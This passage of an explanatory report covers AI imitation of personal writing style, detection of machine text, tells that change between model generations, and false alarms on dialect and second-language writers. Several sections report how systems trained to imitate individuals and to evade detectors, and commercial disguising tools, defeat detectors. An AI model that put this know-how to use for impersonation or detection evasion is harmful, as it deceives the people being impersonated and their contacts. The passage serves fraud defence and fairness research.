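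Fine-tuning changed dialect and slang most clearly in imitations of Junot Díaz, whose narrators mix English, Spanish and slang. Gemini's prompted imitation was oddly poetic and full of clichés, and the expert readers preferred one written by a person. The fine-tuned model used expressions such as *papi chulo* and *las plagas*, and experts praised its humour. Another fine-tuned model, imitating Tony Tulathimutte, adopted his profanity and internet slang, which prompted chatbots tend to tone down. The readers were experts in literature, so their approval doesn't show that people who mix Spanish and English themselves would find the Díaz imitation natural.

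The comparison also favoured the models in some ways. They had learned from whole books, while the human imitators had 20 excerpts. The researchers replaced outputs that copied the author's sentences or left out required content, and had GPT-4o correct errors, so readers didn't see the models' worst attempts. More importantly, readers never had to tell an AI passage from the author's own, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model that imitates Díaz better than a talented graduate student could pass for him.

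### Why a novelist is an easier target than Deb

Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the AI, although it varied widely. Tulathimutte had published only two books, while Haruki Murakami's model was trained on 22.

This doesn't mean a few dozen messages would be enough. By the researchers' estimate, a typical book has 50,000 to 80,000 words, so even two books contain at least 100,000. To write that much, Deb would have to send about 2,800 messages as long as the one to Sam. Many people send that many within a few years, and the man Wellyanto and colleagues imitated had sent about 169,000.

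The bigger difference may be access to the writing. Anyone can buy a novelist's books, but to get Deb's messages an impostor would need her phone, her account or the help of somebody she writes to.

GPT-4o had also probably been trained on a good deal of writing by and about these novelists before the researchers fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning may have refined what the model had already learned about them, which would explain why two books worked about as well as 22. The model has learned nothing comparable about Deb, whose writing is probably also less uniform. A novelist's books are edited and are mostly continuous prose, while Deb may write one way to her nephew and another to her landlord. Gupta and Ishihara found that prompted models imitated consistent reviewers more closely, and the same may be true of fine-tuned models.

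None of these experiments trained a model on one private person's messages and then tested it on that person's family. The closest equivalent for dialect communities is the work of Painter and colleagues, who trained small models to write three varieties of English.

### Machine style that survives attempts to hide it

An impostor may not need to train a model on the victim's writing. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) studied a system that had learned from many Reddit users how to imitate individual writers, and could then imitate a new writer from a small set of samples.

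The researchers first tested general ways of evading detectors, which make text look less machine-like without imitating anyone's style. Their main detector, StyleDetect, uses style embeddings to check how similar a questioned text is in style to 100 texts by language models. They compared it with probability-based detectors on Reddit comments.

One test used models trained specifically to fool Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, while StyleDetect's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Training models to fool StyleDetect itself had no more effect on its AUROC. Across all evasion methods, StyleDetect averaged 0.95, compared with 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT.

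StyleDetect's examples of machine text gave it an advantage, so the researchers gave the same 100 examples to a detector that compared meaning instead of style. That detector averaged only 0.73, which is good evidence that the style itself helped distinguish the machine text.

Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that general evasion fails because people share no single style, so a model can move away from typical machine text without writing like any actual person. Prompting for a particular person's style wasn't enough either. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote comments to match samples of someone's writing, StyleDetect's AUROC was still 0.98, which fits the earlier verification tests of prompted imitations.

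The specially trained system did much better because it was trained both to imitate specific people and to avoid detection. None of the researchers' nine detectors, including those based on style, could reliably identify its output from a single text.

Detection recovered when the researchers averaged the scores of several texts from the same source. Five texts were enough to detect the system's output on blogs, but it stayed hard to detect on Reddit with up to 50. The researchers attribute the difference to the system's training on Reddit comments, which are much less formal than blog posts.

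### The limit on any detector

A detector may fail because it is badly designed, or because the text doesn't contain enough information. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains how to separate these possibilities with a quantity called total variation distance, or TV. Imagine that we know the probability of every possible text when a person writes, P_H(x), and when an AI writes, P_A(x). Then:

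TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if people and the AI write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, even the best possible detector is wrong ½(1 − TV) of the time.

Suppose that 60% of a model's messages and 40% of a person's contain a semicolon, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The shares with and without a semicolon each differ by 0.2, so the total variation distance (TV) is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2. The best possible detector would flag every message with a semicolon and be wrong 40% of the time.

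TV also limits AUROC. For any threshold, the share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that flags 10% of human texts can catch at most 30% of machine texts. AUROC is the average share caught over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so this gives:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Averaging the largest possible share caught over all false positive rates gives the same result. As the false positive rate rises from 0 to 0.8, that share rises from 0.2 to 1 and averages 0.6. It stays at 1 for the remaining 0.2 of the range, so the overall average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. A real detector may do worse, but better software cannot raise it above this limit.

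Nobody can calculate TV exactly for real writing, but a detector's accuracy sets a lower bound on it. The best classifier in *When Detection Fails* classified 71.6% of tweets correctly, which requires a TV of at least 2 × 0.716 − 1, or about 0.43. The fine-tuned models' tweets therefore still differed detectably from the human ones. GPTZero and the readers did so badly because they didn't use the right differences to tell the tweets apart.

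As Schnell points out, there is also no single distribution of human writing, so TV depends on whose writing we compare with the machine's. A model fine-tuned on thousands of people's text messages might produce messages that are very close to those of texters in general but still easy to distinguish from Deb's. The same limit applies to a verifier that compares Deb's messages with imitations of them, but with a different TV.

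### Why several messages are better than one

Pooling several texts can raise the limit, because small differences add up. In the semicolon example, a detector could read three messages and call the writer a machine if at least two contain a semicolon. The chance that at least two do is 0.648 if the model wrote them and 0.352 if the person did. The difference, 0.296, is the new TV. The table continues the calculation, assuming that the messages are independent.

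| Messages | TV | Best possible accuracy | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 65% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 73% | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 85% | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 98% | above 0.99 |

How quickly the limit rises depends on the kind of tell. Suppose instead that 20% of the model's messages contain a phrase Deb never uses, with no other difference. TV for one message is again 0.2. But TV for nine messages is now the chance that the phrase appears at least once, which is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 0.87, compared with 0.47 in the semicolon example. An expression Deb would never write is therefore much more useful over a long exchange than a habit the model overdoes.

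Real messages are not fully independent, so each new one adds somewhat less than in the table. Pooling also assumes that one source wrote everything. If a swindler writes half the messages by hand, or Deb uses a chatbot for only some of hers, averaging them all may hide the difference. If a model matched somebody's writing exactly, more text would not help.

The pooled messages have to be the suspicious ones. Years of genuine messages from Deb tell Sam how she writes, but he has only one message from the person now asking him for money. Rivera Soto and colleagues note that teachers often have a student's earlier essays and that platforms keep a user's whole posting history, so both can judge a source by many texts.

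## Comparisons of tells across model generations

Reading fifty messages instead of one helps only if the reader knows which tells to look for, and these may change with each new model. Developers or users can remove a particular habit, such as a favourite word. Models can also move closer to human writing, or further from it, in many features at once. And people can pick up a model's habit themselves, so that it no longer distinguishes them from machines even if the models stay the same.

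Changes in people's writing can weaken a tell as much as changes in models can. Suppose a model uses a certain word in 20% of its texts and people use it in 1% of theirs. Finding the word then gives a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a machine. The ratio drops to 4 if the model cuts its rate to 4% or if people raise theirs to 5%.

### The rise and fall of *delve*

The verb *delve* is probably the best-documented tell. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. *Delve* appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. *Intricate*, *realm* and *showcase* also rose and then fell, but *underscore* kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. In 2024, *delve* was nearly as common in papers that never mentioned language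 models as in papers that did, so authors weren't just quoting chatbots.

The use of *delve* began to fall soon after people started talking about the word. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that *delve* and *showcasing* peaked in preprints between January and March 2024, and that well-known AI words as a group began to decline in April. The more ordinary *significant* kept rising. They think people kept using chatbots but avoided the words that would give them away. The timing fits that explanation, but word counts from published papers can't show whether authors deleted *delve* or the models had stopped producing it.

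Other fields changed more slowly. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), the share of articles containing *delve* fell from 4.9% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025, which was still about four times the 2022 level. Of the 80 AI-associated terms it tracked, 30 became less common in 2025, but the share of articles containing *leverage* rose from 7.0% to 10.3%. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that a group of marker words appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words in engineering abstracts in 2025, about twice as often as the earlier trend predicted, although their frequency began to decline that year.

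Less famous words seem to last longer as tells. To estimate how many papers involved AI, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) had to use words that the publicity hadn't affected, such as *crucial* and *potential*. Russell and colleagues' expert readers also looked for *crucial*, but it is an ordinary word, so a single use is much weaker evidence than *delve* was in 2023.

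### The em dash in models and in people's writing

The em dash became the most widely discussed punctuation tell. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays of about 1,000 words, usually ten per condition. One set of prompts only asked for an essay, while the other also told the model to avoid headings, lists and other formatting. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

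| Writer | Plain request | Told to avoid formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| People (eight published essays) | 3.23 | – |

OpenAI's models first used more em dashes and then far fewer, which reversed the tell within about a year. By these figures, each dash in an essay raises the odds that GPT-4.1 wrote it, rather than a person, by a factor of 3.3. When the alternative is GPT-5.4, each dash raises the odds of a human author by a factor of 2.3. The human average is only a rough guide, though, because the eight essays behind it ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words.

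Users can also remove the tell. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would obey a custom instruction to avoid em dashes, according to Digital Trends. When Freeburg banned em dashes outright, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none, while GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

People's writing changed on a different schedule. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined the discussion sections of medical preprints. About 4% contained an em dash through 2023, 8.0% in 2024, 20.3% in 2025 and 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. Acknowledgments, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot, showed essentially no increase, so a change in the preprint website's software is an unlikely explanation. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that em dashes also became more common in press releases from the US Congress.

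Kosch and colleagues found no unusual rise in em dashes in CHI papers until 2026, when dashes between words jumped from 1.21 to 2.08 per 1,000. So published writing still contained many em dashes when OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.4, had largely stopped using them. Some authors may have used older models or other companies' models, and papers appear months after people write them. A reader who learned in 2025 to suspect em dashes could now suspect many human writers and miss text from GPT-5.4.

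Standard keyboards have no em dash key, so people outside professional writing seldom use the character. If someone has never sent one before, an em dash in a message signed with their name is evidence that they didn't write it, regardless of how often the average model uses em dashes. The evidence is weak if their phone's autocorrect can insert one.

### Slang newer than the model

A model's training data ends at a date called its training cutoff. If a slang word appears after that date, the model can't have learned it in training. Someone who uses the word naturally is therefore more likely to be a person, unless the model could have learned it another way.

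The absence of new slang or swearing is much weaker evidence, because most genuine messages contain neither. Someone Deb's age might never use new slang.

*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested two models on queer slang, including rare and newly formed terms. The models sometimes called a term unknown, took it for a misspelling or invented a meaning. Neither could define *lesbotorium* in isolation, but both worked out its meaning from a sentence that used it. An impostor who pastes in a few of the victim's messages may therefore give the model enough context to understand a word that was absent from its training data.

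A web search can have the same effect once people have used or explained the word online, and the next model may learn the word in training. A search is little help with a family nickname or a joke among five friends, but the victim's own messages may contain them.

A model can also define a word without knowing who uses it. The two models sometimes left out that a term belonged to Black or Latino queer communities, or that it could be hurtful coming from an outsider. A member of the community might notice when a model uses a word correctly but poses as someone who wouldn't say it. This kind of mistake could persist in models with later training cutoffs, although nobody seems to have tested whether it exposes impostors.

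There also seems to be no measurement of how long people use a new word before chatbots can use it too. *KoAGE* (2026) examines whether models know, learn and coin new Korean words, and *KoNeoBench* (2026) tests whether they understand them. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) used invented slang, which no model could have seen in training. These papers test vocabulary and comprehension. To measure the delay, researchers would have to follow real words from their first appearance and check repeatedly whether a model, with and without web search, uses them as people do.

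### Newer models on the same writing task

A model can lose one well-known habit and still write no more like a person. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions by two groups of models. Each model received the headline and the first three words of the real paragraph. The older group, released before October 2023, had no chatbot training, while the newer group, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, did.

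| Measure | *New York Times*, 2023–24 | Older models | *New York Times*, 2025 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length in words | 22 | 18–19 | 22 | 26–30 |
| Sentences of 15 words or fewer | 33% | 35–39% | 32% | 1–4% |
| Sentence fragments | 13% | 10–13% | 12% | 2% |

The newspaper's style hardly changed, but the newer models almost stopped writing short sentences. They also used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than the older models, whose range was already narrower than the journalists'. They tended to avoid names, dates and measurements. GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone and used very few em dashes here. Its essays for Freeburg contained more em dashes than the human average, so one model's habits can differ a lot between genres.

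The newer models had chatbot training and a more detailed prompt, and either could account for the difference, so these results don't show that models become less human from one generation to the next. Size is a less likely explanation, because Mistral's two models both had seven billion parameters, yet the share of short sentences fell from 38% in the older one to 4% in the newer one. Even the newer models date from 2024.

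Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared chatbot essays generated in 2024 and 2026. Other researchers had generated the 2024 essays with six models, on four topics including climate and health misinformation, and Rudnicka and Juzek gave the same prompts to six models in 2026. They analysed how often each model used 150 common words in its essays on health misinformation. The main pattern in those frequencies separated the models by generation more clearly than by company. The 2024 group favoured *individuals*, *informed* and *significant*, while the 2026 group favoured *because*, *real*, *not* and *but*.

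One model from the 2026 group, Mistral Nemo, fell on the 2024 side. It came out in mid-2024, so the exception supports the idea that the period matters.

Models from the same period can differ widely in how often they use contractions. Claude Haiku went from about 2,600 contractions per million words in its 2024 version to 30,600 in version 4.5, while GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,200, about as many as GPT-4o. A reader who expects machines to avoid contractions would therefore be right about GPT-5.4 Mini but not about Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison included no human essays on the same prompts, so it can't show whether the change in style made the writing more human.

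*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine newer models at or near the frontier, among them GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, with human writing that included 2,934 student essays on the same assignments. All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did. They also more often gave a lifeless subject a verb that normally needs a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail". Most also used longer stacks of nouns.

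The researchers suspect that training for mathematics and coding rewards short, correct answers more than clear ones. To test this, they trained a small model to turn event descriptions into sentences and penalised it for length. It learned to drop optional words such as *that*, even in some constructions that weren't in this training. The experiment shows that training for another purpose can create a new tell, but it doesn't prove that the large models acquired theirs this way.

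A single release can also reverse the trend. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these hard-to-read features, clearly so in eight.

### Whether machine text is more varied

Researchers disagree about whether language models use a wider or narrower range of words than people, in large part because they count different things. Zeng and Nini found more variety in GPT-4o's imitations of emails, text messages and tweets, but Rudnicka and Juzek cite a survey of 44 studies in which lower lexical diversity was one of the most consistent findings about AI text.

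The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer. If the first 100 words of an essay include 60 different ones, the ratio is 0.6. If the next 900 words add 240 new ones, the ratio drops to 0.3, even though the vocabulary has grown to 300. This is why GPT-3.5, which wrote short essays, had one of the highest ratios in Rudnicka and Juzek's comparison but a small vocabulary. Zeng and Nini avoided the problem by cutting texts to equal length.

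Gude and colleagues also use the word "lexical", but they count grammatical classes of words, such as verbs that take a noun as their object. The list *broken car, dead phone, old coat* has six different words and *old car, old car, old car* has two, so their type-token ratios are 1 and 0.33. But each list has three adjectives and three nouns, so they score the same on a measure of grammatical variety. A model can therefore use many different words and still score low on grammatical variety.

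| Comparison | What the researchers counted | Machine text compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Nini: personal messages | different words, at equal length | more varied |
| Gude and colleagues: news, older models | grammatical classes of word | more varied |
| Gude and colleagues: news, newer models | grammatical classes of word | less varied |

Genre probably explains part of the rest. People repeat stock phrases in private messages, whereas reporters have to name new people and places and quote new statements. A message from Deb might look suspicious because it uses too few stock phrases, and a fake news report because its sentences are too uniform.

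Variety within one text is also different from variety between texts. Rudnicka and Juzek found that a model's texts differ less from one another than one person's do, although the human texts in their study answered different prompts. A model can therefore use fresh wording in each message and still write them all in the same manner. Kosch and colleagues found that vocabulary grew more varied after 2023 in papers that people wrote, some presumably with AI help. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper was slightly higher than usual from 2021 to 2025, then returned to normal in 2026.

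### People who write and talk like models

It is hard to tell from published text whether people have adopted AI style, because a chatbot may have written the text. Pew Research Center analysed 490,000 English-language items from the web and found that words and punctuation characteristic of AI writing had become more common since ChatGPT's release. That could mean that chatbots are writing more of the text, that people are imitating AI style more, or both.

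Unscripted speech is better evidence. Kosch and colleagues report that Yakura and colleagues found AI-favoured words becoming more common in academics' spontaneous speech on podcasts. They linked the rise to ChatGPT with a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that a Max Planck Institute study also found *delve* in many YouTube talks that seemed unscripted. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) looks for traces of AI language in conversation, using ordinary synonyms for comparison. Several synonyms, including *understand* and *explore*, fell by only a few per cent, which was not statistically significant.

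Convergence could also erase the signs of where a writer comes from. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, fine-tuned two models to identify an author's first language, or variety of English, from the abstract of a scientific paper. The models chose from eight options, including British and American English, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the models' accuracy on papers in language technology from three periods.

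| Model | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

Between 70% and 82% of the drop came before the last period, so chatbots can't have started the trend. The further drop after 2022 was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest machine translation, which improved greatly around 2016, as a cause, though changes in subject matter could also have contributed. They inferred each author's background from names and workplaces, so some labels may be wrong.

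The results behind the averages differ widely. Abstracts by Japanese authors became much harder to identify, while those by Chinese authors were about as easy to identify in the last period as in the first. Gemma increasingly mistook British English for American.

When Utami and Sasano had language models rewrite the abstracts, identification became much harder, even for papers from before 2016. Rewriting had a larger effect than the change between periods, presumably because many authors don't have a chatbot rewrite everything. Heavier chatbot use could remove more of these signs, at least from formal writing. Scientific abstracts are weak evidence of whether people will stop using dialect in text messages, such as *needs fixed* in Pittsburgh.

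Even the use of function words changes over time. Kosch and colleagues used function words alone to distinguish papers from 2021–2023 from those from 2024–2026, with an AUROC of 0.86. The same method reached only 0.58 for papers from either side of 2014. If Deb's known messages are ten years old, some differences from a new one may be due to the date rather than a different writer, so an examiner should prefer recent samples.

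### How long a tell lasts

The turning points are clearest for famous habits: *delve* in preprints in spring 2024, and em dashes in OpenAI's models between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. A typical lifespan is much harder to estimate, because researchers tend to track habits that are already notorious, which developers and users have the most reason to remove, and often have only two or three dates to compare. *Underscore* was still becoming more common at CHI in 2026, so its lifespan is unknown.

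No comparable series of tests tracks dialect or personal style across model generations. Dunlap and McCoy's counts of African American English cover small models from 2024, and later tests of newer chatbots used different tasks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each mostly failed a test of imitating individuals, but those tests aren't directly comparable either. Measuring progress would require giving successive models the same person's writing, the same instructions and the same judge. The judge would have to stay fixed because chatbots have also become much better at recognising machine text since 2024.

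## False alarms on genuine dialect speakers and second-language writers

If investigators treat unusual language as evidence of fakery, they will accuse some genuine writers whose English isn't what they expected. Researchers have measured these false alarms mostly for machine-text detectors, starting with people who write English as a second language.

### Second-language essays in 2023

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays but only 5.1% of the American ones. Schnell notes that all seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and that there were only two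 essays that none of them flagged.

Liang and colleagues traced much of the gap to perplexity, which is low when text is predictable. Probability-based detectors treat predictable text as machine-written, but people with a limited vocabulary in a second language also write this way. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to 11.6%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study.

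The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as first language, so language may not explain the whole gap. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports a response from Turnitin, which sells a detector, that its own product showed a significant difference only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, second-language writers are most at risk of false alarms in short messages.

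A detector built for one kind of text may avoid the problem. Schnell describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. They reported near-perfect accuracy and no sign that the detectors disadvantaged non-native writers.

### Newer audits by first language

Al Ali and colleagues checked whether the perplexity explanation holds in Czech. They measured entropy, here the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the Log-Likelihood detector's average with the sign reversed. Less predictable text therefore scores higher. On the essays from the 2023 study, entropy averaged 2.50 for the non-native writers and 2.99 for the Americans. In Czech the order reversed, with 3.48 for non-native writers and 3.19 for native ones. A small vocabulary lowers entropy, while grammatical errors raise it. The researchers think errors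 matter more in Czech because its word forms are more complex.

A study of three kinds of Czech detector found no systematic bias against non-native writers in any of them. Genre made far more difference. The simplest detector, which relies on word frequencies, flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of native ones, but 80.2% of thesis abstracts that students had written before ChatGPT existed.

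*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit by first language for English. It ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. Most of the detectors scored English learners' essays as more machine-like, but the effect was usually small, and learner status contributed substantially to errors in only four detectors. More accurate detectors tended to be less biased. The best, Desklib, had an AUROC of 0.994 and almost no gap between learners and other students.

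*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) found the opposite of the 2023 pattern. A detector set to catch 90% of machine texts from familiar sources flagged 8.0% of formal essays by native speakers and about 0.1% of essays by English learners. The detector responded to how typical a text was, and polished native prose was the most typical. The table compares the false positive rates.

| Test | Second-language writers | Native writers |
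|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues: English essays, average of seven detectors | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| Al Ali and colleagues: Czech essays, word-frequency detector | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| Al Ali and colleagues: the same detector, advanced writers | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Smirnov: English essays, adjusted threshold | about 0.1% | 8.0% |

Smirnov argues that detectors can't recognise text from unfamiliar models without also raising false alarms on formal human writing. To catch 90% of such text, the detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections. The newest detectors had near-zero false positive rates in Desai and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the best systems no longer face this trade-off, at least on English text as a whole.

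The false-alarm rate varies widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by second-language authors. They treated the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as human-written. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of these, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and a RoBERTa classifier 93.1%. The study had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so these figures don't show whether the detectors flag second-language writers more often. A low rate also doesn't prove that a detector works, because one that never flags anything would score 0%.

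### Dialect and race

There is much less evidence about dialect. Smirnov's detector flagged only about 0.1% of interviews with AAE speakers at the adjusted threshold. But these were transcripts of speech, which few people submit to a detector, and the result may not hold for tweets or text messages written in AAE.

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four open detectors on AAE tweets, Singlish and standard American English. They treat low recall as a sign that a detector mistakes people for machines. Desklib's recall was low for all three, at 0.20 for AAE, 0.26 for Singlish and 0.35 for standard American English.

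However, these scores can't safely be converted into false positive rates, because the published figures for another detector, RADAR, are inconsistent. Its recall on AAE is given as 0.52 and its precision, the share of its verdicts for one class that are correct, as 0.30. Basu and colleagues say they paired every human text with one machine text, so the two classes should be the same size. With 1,000 texts in each, that recall means 520 correct verdicts, and that precision then requires about 1,213 wrong ones, but only the 1,000 texts in the other class could produce them.

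More data exist on race than on dialect, but race is a poor substitute for dialect. In Stowe and colleagues' audit, most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag those by Black students. The data recorded each student's race but not whether the essay contained any AAE. Many Black students write school essays in standard English, so the result doesn't show that detectors are less likely to flag writing in AAE.

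When race and learner status were considered together, seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag non-White English learners than other students, while only one was more likely to flag White learners. This contrast is partly due to sample size, since small differences are easier to confirm in a larger group and there were 9,443 non-White learners but 1,221 White ones. Three human experts who judged a sample of the essays showed no significant bias, but they were only 45% to 53% accurate, about the same as guessing.

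None of these audits provides a usable false positive rate on AAE or a regional dialect for a current commercial detector, or for a chatbot used as one. They also don't cover authorship verification, so they don't show whether a verifier is more likely to reject a genuine message when its writer uses dialect.

### Disinformation detectors and rule-made dialect

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) covered far more varieties (50) but tested a different task. Its 16 detectors were meant to classify the content of a text as real or fake news, regardless of whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

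Converting human-written texts from standard American English into dialect lowered the detectors' F1 scores by 1.4% to 3.6%. Scores on AI-generated text stayed stable. On a mixture of the two, some detectors' scores fell by more than 33%. F1 combines two kinds of error, so these drops don't show how often a detector would call a true story false because of its dialect.

Software, rather than dialect speakers, produced the test texts by applying up to 189 grammatical rules from the eWAVE database. The linguists working with Oh and colleagues often disputed that database's ratings. The software changed "will join forces" to "finna join forces", and "our democracy is" to "our democracys are". A real speaker would choose forms to suit the topic and the reader, and might well write a news report in standard English. The experiment is good evidence that grammatical changes can disrupt a classifier,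 though it only weakly indicates how often classifiers misclassify real speakers' writing.

### Why genuine writers fail authenticity tests

Many people switch between languages or varieties of a language depending on whom they are addressing, which linguists call code-switching. This can mislead anyone who has seen a person write in only one of them.

In an invented example, Deb uses a Pittsburgh form in 40% of her texts to family but only 2% of her messages to strangers, while an impostor would use one in 10% of messages. Deb sends a forum moderator ten messages, none with a Pittsburgh form, and the moderator treats them as independent. If the moderator compares them with her family texts, the likelihood ratio is (0.60/0.90)¹⁰, or about 0.017, which is nearly 60 to 1 against her. If the moderator compares them with her messages to other strangers, the ratio is (0.98/0.90)¹⁰, or about 2.3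 in her favour. The choice of known writing alone changes the result from strong evidence of an impostor to weak evidence of the real Deb.

Mixing languages within a text can also cause false alarms. Smirnov's detector flagged 46.5% of human-written texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, at its default threshold and none at the adjusted threshold. Someone who buys a detector usually gets the default threshold, and may not have enough Hinglish text to discover that it needs changing.

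A test that expects members of a group to use the group's best-known language features will reject many genuine members. De Timmerman and colleagues looked for five features in genuine AAE conversations, and more than a third of the conversations contained none of them. Insiders can also have unrealistic expectations; Sandoval and colleagues' raters, for example, doubted the genuine tweets.

Finally, editing can change whether a detector flags a text. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after a native speaker had edited them. The false positive rate on the 2018–2022 texts rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT but fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for another detector, MAGE. The author and content stayed the same, so wording alone changed the results, and a second-language writer couldn't know in advance whether editing would help.

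Editing with a chatbot raises the risk of being flagged. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of them. After Gemini 3 Flash polished the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The researchers had told Gemini to improve the prose, not just the grammar, so the flags correctly indicated that a machine had affected the wording. They would be false alarms only if a reader took them to mean that the author hadn't done the work.

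Karr and colleagues also found that the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the machine-edited and machine-written abstracts after a commercial tool for disguising AI text had rewritten them. An honest author who uses a chatbot for polishing may therefore be more likely to be accused than a cheat who tries to avoid detection.

Some detectors have a separate label for text that is partly human and partly AI, and counting that label as AI can raise the false positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted as a detection. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" counted too. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts.

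### How many flagged accounts are impostors

The harm also depends on how rare impostors are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of a forum's accounts are impostors and that a language test catches 90% of them. If *f* is the false positive rate, the share of flagged accounts that really are impostors is:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × f)

Among 10,000 accounts, the test flags 180 of the 200 impostors. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 genuine accounts, so about 65% of flagged accounts are impostors. At a rate of 10%, it flags 980 genuine accounts, and about 16% of flagged accounts are impostors.

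A test with a low overall false positive rate can still wrongly flag a minority much more often than everyone else. Suppose a tenth of the genuine accounts belong to dialect speakers, and the test wrongly flags 10% of dialect speakers and 1% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is only 1.9%, but more than half of the people wrongly flagged are dialect speakers.

The test is still of some use when only 16% of flagged accounts belong to impostors, because the rate among all accounts is 2%. A flag may justify a closer look, but not a ban. Suppose the moderator then contacts each flagged user through a channel set up before the suspicion arose, and this check catches 95% of the flagged impostors and wrongly fails 2% of the flagged genuine users. About 171 impostors and 20 genuine users would fail both tests, so about 90% of those who fail both would be impostors.

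The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which may not be true if the second check is another detector. Smirnov found that eight detectors shared much of their bias, and that together they flagged 19.8% of formal human essays, compared with 7.6% for the best single detector. A phone call or a look at someone's drafts is a more useful second check because it doesn't depend on how they write.

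In the example, such checks make 980 genuine users confirm who they are, and if the test is biased, dialect speakers will have to do so more often. A false alarm over a private message is less of a burden. If *dont* or a misplaced semicolon makes Sam suspicious, he can ring his aunt on her old number, which takes a minute. The same cue would be a poor reason to ignore her request without calling.

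### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

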